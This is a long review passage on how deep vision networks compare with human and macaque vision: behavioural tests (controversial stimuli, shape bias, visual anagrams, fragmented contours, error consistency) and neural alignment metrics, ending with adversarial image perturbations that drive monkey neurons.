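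The new study therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures in the style of ImageNet photographs. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN: 128 that vary the picture, and two that set the mixture of the two target classes. It minimised

L = −log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x)

where a and b are the different classes assigned to models A and B. This loss approaches zero only when both models are nearly certain of their assigned classes. An evolutionary search tried 22 candidate pictures at a time and moved toward the better ones, so it needed the models' probabilities but not their gradients. With six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes drawn from eight, and three pictures for each combination, the team had 1,008 images.

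Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two classes that the models had been assigned, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each network agreed with people on 48.6–51.3% of trials with images designed to make it disagree with another model. Each person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine on 85.0–86.8% of trials.

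The contrast between 50% and 86% looks like a measure of how far robust networks are from people, but much of it follows from the design. On every image made for models A and B, one model answers a, the other answers b, and a person must choose one of the two. Each human answer therefore agrees with exactly one of the models:

agreement of people with A + agreement of people with B = 100%

Each of the four networks takes part in three of the six pairs, and every pair has the same number of images, so the four scores must average 50% whichever networks are tested and however people answer. The published scores of 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% do average 50.0%.

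The models' average agreement with people also has to be 50% on every subset of the trials. Reznik and colleagues report that agreement stayed near 50% on images for which all ten people gave the same answer, and on trials where people said they were certain. This rules out one model having done well on the clear images and lost its lead on the ambiguous ones. It cannot show that the models as a group did badly on the clear images, because their average there had to be 50%.

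The design did not determine whether one network would beat the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four models, with realistic variation between individuals. That model then scored 85.5–87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. No model stood out like this in the real data. Within the six pairs of models, people sided with each model on 42.1–57.9% of trials, and none of these splits differed reliably from an even one.

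The draw shows that each of the four networks has errors of its own, where it disagrees with people, and that none clearly has fewer that this search can find. It does not show how far the networks are from human vision. If each network agreed with people on nearly all possible images, and the search found the few exceptions equally easily in each, all four would still score 50%.

Measuring confidence partly avoids the constraint, because two models can be right equally often while one has stronger preferences when it is right. On a scale from −1 to 1 that reflects both the models' and people's confidence, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, reliably above zero but far below the noise ceiling. The transformers' scores were not reliably above zero.

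Networks that were not used to make an image provide a better measure of the gap, because the image's design does not fix their average agreement with people. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images made for pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to 64.6–72.0%. They then tested 17 more robust networks on all 1,008 images. On average, these agreed with individual people on 67.3% of trials, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Relative to the 50% expected by chance, the networks achieved a little over half of the agreement that people have with one another.

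The 81.3% figure is lower than the 85.0–86.8% for the majority because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. It is the right benchmark for whether a network could pass for another participant, and even the best of the 17 networks, at 73.2%, could not. These rates apply only to strange pictures on which two robust networks disagree, and agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher. The 17 may also share some errors with those two, since they learned from similar photographs by similar methods.

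The comparison is also fairer to the networks than the first one because the search targeted neither the 17 networks nor the participants. It targeted weaknesses in particular networks outside that group, and no search has ever targeted a particular person. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual people might have hidden weaknesses of the same kind, but that possibility cannot explain the 14-point gap between two untargeted groups.

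Among the 17 networks, agreement with people was not reliably related to robustness, size or accuracy on ordinary photographs. But with so few networks, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and all of them were already robust. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks on these images, so their results do not show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people. In earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues, people tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

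## Errors on distorted, conflicting and simple images

Researchers also compare people and networks on pictures that were not optimised to fool a network, such as photographs covered in noise, objects with the wrong surface texture, and drawings with most of their lines missing. Networks built before 2020 did far worse than people on many of these. The best recent networks come close to human accuracy on several, and researchers now debate whether they use the same information as people and fail on the same pictures.

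### Shape against texture

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and nearly always named the shape. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, networks trained on ImageNet leaned the other way, with a texture bias of 57.1–82.8% depending on their design. Researchers call this the cue-conflict test and usually report its result as a shape bias:

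shape bias = S / (S + T)

Here S is the number of images that an observer labels by shape and T is the number labelled by texture. The result contradicted a common belief that networks, like people, recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. BagNet, a network that uses only small patches of an image and cannot represent shape, gave the result some support because its errors resembled those of several standard networks.

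Texture bias varies between networks. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and found a stronger shape bias in those trained adversarially and in CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. These networks still chose texture much more often than people did. Training on pictures with altered colours or blur also raises shape bias, and later large models rely on shape even more. The 2019 result is best read as a finding about networks trained on ImageNet in the 2010s.

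*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognises either cue. Suppose one network names the shape in 60 of 100 images and the texture in the other 40, while another names the shape in 6, the texture in 4, and something unrelated in the other 90. Both have a shape bias of 60%, although the second recognises hardly anything in these images.

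*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer that counts as "texture" may depend on any of them. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. People in the 2019 experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

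They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greys. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

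| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

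Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, because the basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. But the comparison is uneven, because by the researchers' own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about half of the texture in place, whereas the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape information. The network might have lost much more accuracy from smoothing if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. The basic ResNet-50 also lost about a fifth of its accuracy from smoothing, while people lost only 2%, so it depended on texture more than people do.

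The shuffling results are harder to reconcile with the 2019 account. Shuffling leaves fine surface patterns intact within each square, so it should do little harm to a network that used only those patterns. The basic ResNet-50 coped with the coarse grid, whose squares were about 75 pixels wide, but not with the fine one, whose squares were about 37. Much of what it used must therefore have been between 37 and 75 pixels across, about the size of an ear or a wheel in many photographs. Shuffling also creates false edges between squares, which may themselves cause errors, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Style transfer copies small pieces of contour, so reliance on the same local detail could count as "texture" in one experiment and "local shape" in the other.

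### The same pieces in a different order

A more direct test for overall shape keeps every local detail and changes only the arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures whose 16 square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only counts local features will give them the same label. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. BagNet scored close to the one pair in 81 expected from guessing among nine classes.

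Scores varied widely among the 86 networks. Two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%) scored 23.6% and 77.8%. The lower-scoring one was trained on labelled photographs, and the other, SigLIP, on captioned ones. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 72, so chance could easily move the higher score by ten points, but it could not explain the 54-point gap between the two. Doshi and colleagues report that the best networks approached the human score.

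Shape bias was a poor guide to this ability, accounting for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores across all the networks. Adversarial training and training on pictures with altered textures both raised shape bias considerably but barely changed the anagram score. A network can become more "shape-biased" by using texture less, without getting better at combining parts. An adversarially trained network can therefore produce perturbations that people recognise and still be poor at detecting how the parts of an animal fit together.

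Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer trained without labels, performs the task. They limited each patch in a chosen layer to information from its close neighbours. When they did this in the middle layers, the anagram score fell sharply. When they instead blocked the neighbours and left only the distant patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore depends on combining information across long distances about halfway through its processing. A supervised transformer with a low score was less affected.

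### Broken outlines, chat models and illusions

People can recognise a drawing of a pan when most of its outline is missing. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, measured this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with separate fragments and varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Half of the participants saw dots, and half saw short lines aligned with the outline. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose from 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3%.

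People and most networks had no trouble with complete outlines, but their results differed on fragmented ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that people's accuracy rose from about 21% with the fewest fragments to 83% with the most, while networks used without retraining rose only from about 7% to 15%. Giving each network a new last layer, trained on 120 fragmented pictures, raised its accuracy to about 25% with the fewest fragments but only 44% with the most. Lack of practice with the format therefore explains only part of the gap, since even the retrained networks gained much less than people did from each additional piece of outline.

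Training set size best predicted how well a network did (correlation 0.81), and networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. The researchers had trained about half of the networks themselves, mostly on small data sets, which widened the range of training set sizes. A wide range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, so the figure may overstate the benefit of more data among networks that are already large. Both people and networks did better with lines than with dots, and the networks' advantage with lines grew with the size of the training set. Networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained to join fragments acquired a stronger shape bias than networks trained specifically to use shape.

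GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, did about as well as people without special training. The researchers had not yet published the pictures, so it could not have memorised the answers. This is good evidence that a chat model can handle one simple visual task that most classifiers fail. It does not show that GPT-4o joins contours as people do, because the comparison used overall accuracy and did not check whether GPT-4o and people missed the same objects. A result from one 2024 model also cannot establish how 2026 models handle other simple tasks, such as counting or following a line through a tangle.

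Illusions would test something different, because the typical human answer to them is wrong. A system that correctly says two lines are equal when people see one as longer is accurate but unlike people. A chat model may also repeat the textbook explanation of a famous illusion from its training data without measuring anything in the picture. Researchers can guard against this by altering the picture so that the textbook answer becomes false. Wichmann and Geirhos warn against treating illusions as adversarial examples for people. Each known illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes, whereas an attacker can perturb almost any photograph to mislead an ordinary network.

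### Noise, blur and masks

Networks' accuracy on distorted photographs has changed quickly. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested three networks on 13 kinds of distortion. When random noise was strong enough to reduce all three to chance, people still chose the right category out of 16 50–60% of the time. Training on one kind of distortion made networks better than people at that kind, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds. Even a network trained on six distortions, including salt-and-pepper noise (black and white specks), did no better on a slightly different type of noise.

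By 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images had come near human accuracy overall on altered images, which targeted training had not achieved, and two had exceeded it. These results come from the test of 52 networks, which used 17 sets of altered images and more than 85,000 human answers. However, no network came close to people on images blurred by low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail.

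In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that structured masks still caused more errors in networks than in people. They laid semi-transparent coloured shapes over photographs from ten distinct classes. Six people, with no time limit, stayed above 93% correct even under the heaviest mask, while the best of five networks was about 87% correct. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked a mask that was especially effective against networks. People also saw only 25 pictures at each level, whereas the networks classified the full set, so the results can be used to compare accuracy but not to determine whether people and networks missed the same pictures.

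One of the two best networks was an ordinary ResNet-50 that had been trained on similar masks. The training also helped with masks of different shapes and angles, but not with masks in unfamiliar colours. This is a milder version of the 2018 problem, in which a network learned to handle the particular change it was trained on and little else.

Zimmerli and colleagues also measured how often various image alterations caused errors in 36 networks. In a statistical analysis that separated the effects of network size and training data, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an error rate 12.5 points lower, but a tenfold increase in data with one only 0.5 points lower. Lonnqvist and colleagues found instead that data matters most, but their sample included networks trained on a few hundred images, and more data helps enormously at that level. Every network in Zimmerli and colleagues' sample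 had already learned from at least 1.2 million images. The larger networks in that sample also tended to have more training data, which makes the two effects hard to distinguish.

A system that is accurate on noisy and masked images can still be fooled by changes designed to mislead it. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that subtly perturbed images still cause vision-language models in public use to answer confidently about something other than what people see in the picture. Szegedy and colleagues described this mismatch in 2013, and it persists in far more capable systems.

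### Whether people and networks miss the same pictures

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), puts a number on image-by-image agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both observers label an image correctly or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The expected agreement is the amount that would arise by chance. Suppose that two observers are each right on 80% of images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then

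κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A κ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they coincide completely. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret the values in between. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce their agreement. In the example, copying half of the answers would be enough.

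In the 2021 data, even the best network's κ with people was only about half the κ between two people. Wichmann and Geirhos take this as strong evidence that networks with human-level accuracy still process images differently from people.

Part of that gap may come from unequal accuracy, because κ cannot be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose that a network is right on 95% of images and people on 60%. They can agree on at most 65% of images, which happens when people also miss every image that the network misses. Chance alone would give 59% agreement (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40), so the highest possible κ is (0.65 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.15. Klein and colleagues show that people in the 2021 experiment were closer to one another in accuracy than they were to the networks, so human pairs could reach a higher κ than pairs of a human and a network.

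The measure is also noisy. For a true κ of 0.5, a test with 400 images gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the size of the difference between people and networks. Many of the 2021 conditions had fewer images than that. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results by resampling the answers. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, so the main finding stands, but most of the ranking of networks is unreliable. No network could be distinguished from its immediate neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses the same human data, only the leader, a CLIP vision transformer, stood out, and any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty that keeps accuracy near 75%.

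Another drawback of averaging over all distortions is that mild blur and near-total static test different things. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, re-sorted the 2021 images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. People did no better than guessing in 11 of the 65 conditions. Agreement about errors means little there, because the errors show almost nothing about what the observer saw. Xu and colleagues left the most extreme conditions out of their comparison with networks.

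Convolutional networks matched people's errors better than vision transformers did on mild distortions, but worse on severe ones. CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on captioned images, did well at both levels, but no network came close to the agreement between people. Xu and colleagues suggest that transformers depend less on fine texture, which severe distortion destroys. Differences in accuracy could also produce some of this pattern, because the researchers matched conditions by how hard people found them but did not match networks to people in accuracy. Transformers often remain very accurate under mild distortion, while convolutional networks fail badly under heavy blur and noise. Either mismatch with human accuracy lowers κ.

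They also checked which wrong label each observer gave. When two people misread a mildly distorted picture, they often give the same wrong label, because the distortion makes the object look like a particular other object. Several networks came close to the human level on this measure. Networks may therefore fail on different pictures than people do, but be misled in similar ways when they fail. A shared mistake does not show what caused it, but maps of the image regions that people and models use can help identify the cause.

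### The standard for a model of human vision

Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between using a network as a tool and using it as a model. A scientist can use a network to analyse data or generate test images without claiming that it works like the brain. A network offered as a model of human behaviour should match people's accuracy, including on unusual and distorted images, and make errors on the same images. It should also help to explain how recognition works, but they think that a system with millions of opaque connections does this poorly, however well it predicts behaviour. In 2023 they judged networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" models of rapid object recognition, and stressed that this judgement applied to the networks of the time.

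They support it with a thought experiment. One could assemble a set of adversarial images and objects seen from odd angles, on which networks would score near zero and people would do well, and a set of distorted images on which networks would do well and people would fail. If people and networks recognised objects in the same way, neither set could exist. Like a search for controversial stimuli, this method can show that they differ but not by how much.

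Jeffrey Bowers, who helped reanalyse the answers about fooling images, went further in 2022, arguing with colleagues that there are "deep problems" with neural networks as models of human vision. Wichmann and Geirhos reply that much of this dispute comes from people wanting different things from a model. Networks predict human object recognition better than any earlier model, but they also fail many controlled tests and explain little, so enthusiasts and critics both have sound evidence. Wichmann and Geirhos object more firmly to inferring a limit on all networks from one network's failure, because another design, or the same design with different training data, may succeed at a task that AlexNet fails.

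The results on broken outlines support this. Critics, including Bowers and colleagues, had reported that networks fail to group parts into wholes as people do. Most of the networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested failed, but the ability improved with more training data and came with the human preference for lines over dots. People, however, don't need five billion labelled or captioned pictures to recognise a broken outline. Wichmann and Geirhos note that networks sometimes require more images than a person could see in a lifetime, and suggest that people start with a brain structured for learning from little data. So a network could equal human performance and still be a poor account of how human vision develops.

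## Comparisons with recordings from the brain

Recordings of brain activity let researchers compare the representations behind the answers that people and networks give in behavioural tests. In macaques, electrodes in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex record electrical spikes from a few neurons at each site. In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons.

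### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

Linear prediction tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activity can reproduce the response of a neuron or voxel. Researchers show the same images to the brain and the network, then use some of the images to find weights w such that

r(x) ≈ w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x) + b

Here r(x) is the neuron's response to image x, and a₁(x) to aₙ(x) are the activities of the network's units. A layer often has more units than there are images, which makes a perfect fit easy and meaningless. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (ridge regression) and score the fit on images they did not use for fitting. The score is often R², the share of the variation in the response that the weighted sum accounts for.

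Representational similarity analysis compares which images each system treats as alike. In the version that Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) use in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the dissimilarity of two images is one minus the correlation between the patterns of activity they produce. Suppose that three photographs show a cat, a dog and a truck:

| Pair | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
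|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cat and truck | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A network's score is the correlation between its column and the brain's. Network A scores 0.95. Network B represents the dog and the truck as similar, perhaps because both stand on grass, so it scores −0.26. Real studies use many more images. For example, 515 images make 132,355 pairs.

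Linear prediction is the easier test for a network to pass. The fit can give zero weight to every unit that responds to grass and use only the few that behave like the neuron, so even Network B might predict the neuron well. The similarity matrix in this example weights all the units equally, so a network can score badly because of activity that has no counterpart in the recorded region.

### Accuracy and the match to monkey neurons

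In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in macaque IT cortex do, and that the networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained directly to predict their responses. If the trend had continued, engineers would have produced better models of the brain just by building better classifiers.

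Linsley and colleagues argue that the trend has reversed. Some of their evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour. For IT cortex, Brain-Score predicts the recordings linearly from each layer of a network and reports the best layer's score. These scores rose with accuracy until networks labelled about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, then fell among more accurate networks.

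The 70% figure applies to the best brain scores at each level of accuracy, not to the average network. The network at the turning point came from a workshop paper on improving predictions of neural responses, so part of the peak may reflect efforts to score well on this benchmark. Researchers who build the most accurate classifiers seldom try to do that.

A second comparison largely avoids this problem. Linsley and colleagues compared about 370 networks, from a standard software library covering a decade of computer vision, with recordings from the posterior part of IT cortex. The monkeys had looked at different places in natural images, which gave a map of each neuron's activity across an image. Again the match first improved with accuracy and then worsened. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, matched the neurons no better than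 a small 2019 network designed for phones.

The researchers also looked for features of the networks that might explain the scores. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and larger training sets were associated with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, neither these factors nor the network's type, depth or number of weights explained the differences. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the methods behind recent gains in accuracy have nothing to do with how primates see. The analysis is too weak to support so strong a conclusion, because splitting the networks at the turning point reduces the variation in accuracy within each group, which makes a modest relationship harder to detect.

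### Maps of what people find important

The third comparison uses human judgments about which parts of an image matter. In ClickMe, an online game, people teach a "virtual student" to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identify them. Different people highlight similar parts, and these parts help people recognise the object more than eye-catching parts do. For each photograph, the researchers computed the gradient of a network's decision with respect to the pixels, smoothed it into a map, and correlated it with the map of human highlights.

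An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people, capturing about half of the variation in their maps. More accurate networks did much worse. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which people rarely highlighted.

Accuracy itself may not cause this decline. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so robust networks tend to have middling scores, and most of the more accurate networks have had no such training. Adversarial training also acts directly on the gradient from which the researchers made the maps. The peak could therefore arise more because adversarial training improves the match than because higher accuracy worsens it. Linsley and colleagues report that training networks to match the human maps improves their match to IT neurons, so high accuracy does not appear to rule out a better match.

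Behavioural comparisons had often given the opposite result. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate networks have repeatedly agreed better with people's decisions, and have even made more similar errors. In 2024, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and reported the same split between behaviour and neurons. As the networks grew, their match to human behaviour kept improving, while their match to neurons levelled off.

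### Human recordings in which stronger networks do better

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared networks with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings from people looking at thousands of photographs. Their main analysis covers ConvNeXts, a family of modern convolutional networks, and the extrastriate body area, a brain region that responds strongly to pictures of bodies. Networks that did better on ImageNet predicted this region's activity better, and the median network reached roughly 60% of the noise ceiling. The more accurate networks also predicted one another's activity better, which suggests that accurate networks come to represent images in similar ways.

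Even the smallest ConvNeXts label more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the study covers the range in which Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The relationship weakened but remained significant when Yu and colleagues pooled 51 networks of four types.

Much of the improvement may come from training data. In the researchers' ranking of ConvNeXts trained without captions, the 11 that matched the brain least well were all trained only on the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million photographs, and they ranged from the smallest version to one of the largest. Nearly all the networks first trained on a bigger collection ranked above them. Bigger collections also raise accuracy, so accuracy and brain match would rise together even if accuracy itself did not improve the match.

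In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) used the same fMRI collection but compared similarity matrices. They trained small networks to predict what the eye would land on next as it moved around a scene. Several of these matched the higher visual cortex better than a large set of leading vision networks, the best of which was EfficientNet-B3, a fairly small convolutional network from 2019. The new networks had the advantage of training on other photos from the collection that supplied the test scenes. But networks with the same design that were trained to name the objects in scenes, or to predict captions for them, did worse.

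The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Comparison | Recordings | Measure | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, Brain-Score | Macaque IT cortex | Linear prediction, best layer | Public submissions | Best scores fall above about 70% accuracy |
| Linsley and colleagues, second data set | Macaque posterior IT cortex | Prediction of activity maps | About 370 from a standard library | Match improves, then worsens |
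| Yu and colleagues | Human fMRI, mainly the body area | Linear prediction from 300 components | Mostly ConvNeXts | Match improves with accuracy |
| Thorat and colleagues | Human fMRI, higher visual cortex | Similarity matrices, best layer | Glimpse-predicting and leading networks | A small 2019 network is the best of the leading ones |

The difference between monkeys and people is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thorat and colleagues used human recordings, and the biggest or newest networks did not rank highest there either. Brain region also explains little within the human data, because Yu and colleagues report similar patterns in early, intermediate and higher visual areas. But no human region corresponds exactly to the recorded part of the macaque brain, and a voxel averages over so many neurons that it may hide differences that electrodes detect.

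The choice of metric could contribute to the difference in results. Yu and colleagues and Brain-Score both use linear prediction, but Yu and colleagues describe each image by one list of numbers per network, reduced to 300 components, whereas Brain-Score uses whichever of a network's layers predicts best. A less accurate network whose middle layers match the brain well could therefore score high on Brain-Score and low in the fMRI study.

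The results seem most likely to differ because the studies chose different networks and statistics. Most of Yu and colleagues' networks belong to one family and differ in size and training data, so their result mainly shows the effect of enlarging one design. Linsley and colleagues compared many designs and training methods, and drew their trend through the networks that best matched the recordings at each level of accuracy. The average match can rise with accuracy within a family while the best match from any network falls. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare the same networks with both the monkey and the human recordings, using both measures, which none of these studies did.

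### Scores that cannot tell networks apart

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a higher score means a more brain-like network. Höfling and colleagues questioned this assumption in April 2026. They compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from 19 visual regions in ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a network trained on unlabelled video, scored highest overall. Yet in most regions several others were "effectively equivalent", meaning their average scores fell within the 95% confidence interval of the leader's. The best-matched networks included CLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs, and one trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. Because these networks were trained so differently, a high score is little help in explaining what makes a network resemble the brain.

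With ten people, the confidence intervals are wide. The test also compares averages, although a person with noisy recordings probably lowers every network's score. Comparing two networks person by person might separate some of them. It would not solve another problem, which is that with linear prediction, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is probably because one person's fMRI recordings are noisy and a network's activity is not, rather than because a network such as V-JEPA 2 is more like a person's brain than another person's brain is. When Höfling and colleagues used the average of nine people to predict the tenth, the human benchmark was much higher.

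They therefore proposed a different test, which measures how well the activity of one region in one person, such as V1, matches the activity of each of the 19 regions in another person. For V1, the resulting list of 19 scores is high for V1 and its neighbours and lower for regions with other functions. This list, the region's alignment pattern, was very similar from person to person and differed between regions. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce the same list.

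None of the networks reproduced these patterns as well as people's brains reproduced one another's. The V-JEPA networks did badly in most regions despite their high scores. They linearly predicted activity in V1 and in much later regions about equally well, but a good model of V1 should not contain the complex features that later regions add. Requiring both a high score and the right pattern left far fewer candidates in most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can be useful for predicting brain activity without working as the brain does, a distinction that Wichmann and Geirhos also draw.

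### Altering pictures to change what neurons do

A network's predictions may correlate with a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs only because some features tend to occur together. Fur and faces, for example, often appear in the same picture, so a network that responds to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to faces. Researchers can test for this by using the network to alter a picture, showing the altered picture to a monkey and checking whether the neuron responds as predicted. These experiments also test directly whether small, computed changes can affect a primate's visual system, while people's answers provide only indirect evidence.

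*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) shows the need for such tests. Models of brain activity built on standard and on adversarially trained networks predicted recorded responses about equally well, but small adversarial perturbations disturbed the predictions of the standard ones far more. At least one kind of model must therefore mispredict how the brain responds to small changes in a picture, even though both do well on ordinary pictures.

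**Faces of people and monkeys.** In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues altered pictures of human faces to try to make them register as monkey faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and showed the same pictures to people, who had at least a second to look. The average (root-mean-square) change to the pictures was between 14 and 28 levels out of 255.

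Perturbations made to fool 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the recorded neurons or on people's answers, even at the largest size. The researchers then attacked a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey. At the largest size, people called about 64% of the altered human faces monkeys, and about 19% produced neural activity that a classifier labeled as a monkey face. Blending each human face with the most similar monkey face worked less well on people, so the perturbations from the fitted network were more efficient than a simple mixture. But blending worked best for turning monkey faces into human ones, or noise into faces.

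People called half of the human faces monkeys only after a change of about 27 levels, while 1.4 levels were enough for the networks. Yuan and colleagues warn that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because they could attack the networks directly but had only a rough model of the neurons. In the same experiment, the pictures that worked on the monkeys' neurons tended to work on people too, about as consistently as the noise in the data allowed. The networks' responses were usually less similar to those of either species. This is further evidence that the difference between monkeys and people matters less than the difference between primates and networks, at least for faces.

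**How sensitive a neuron is.** Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used much smaller changes in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They defined the sensitivity of a neural site, or of a unit in a network, as

s(ε) = average over images x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where σ is how much the response normally varies from one image to another. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

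1. The team fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to recordings from 21 sites in the IT cortex of one monkey.
2. They used it to compute perturbations with L2 sizes between 1 and 10, which would average from under one level to about seven in a picture of the usual size.
3. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, retrained the model on the new responses, and repeated the cycle over six days.

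At the smallest size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last because the attack had improved, not because the neurons had become more sensitive.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons' true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured, because the team used an imperfect model of them to design the attacks.

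A perturbation of about size 4 was enough to make a site respond to its least preferred kind of picture as strongly as to its favourite. At size 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite pictures. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like the favourite kind. For example, a site that prefers faces may fire strongly at an altered picture of a dog that still looks like a dog.

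People's answers are harder to change. In the 2023 experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, they had only begun to shift toward the intended class at a perturbation size of about 9. The tasks and species differ, but recognition presumably depends on many neurons, and after an attack on a single site most of the others can still signal "dog". Guo and colleagues' result therefore does not show that people's recognition is as easy to disturb as a robust network's.

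*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* describes six experiments in three monkeys in which the researchers tried to control several neural sites at once. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images and fitted a model to about ten sites. Overnight, they used the model to compute a perturbation for each picture in a new set, intended to raise activity at chosen sites and leave the others unchanged. They tested the perturbations on the second day.

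Across about 40 target patterns, the intended change averaged 2.7 times the normal variation in the sites' activity. Side effects, measured on the same scale, were about two-fifths as large. For example, one site that normally fired 54–294 times a second fired 514 times on average. The model had predicted larger intended changes and smaller side effects than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture, so the researchers computed one for each.

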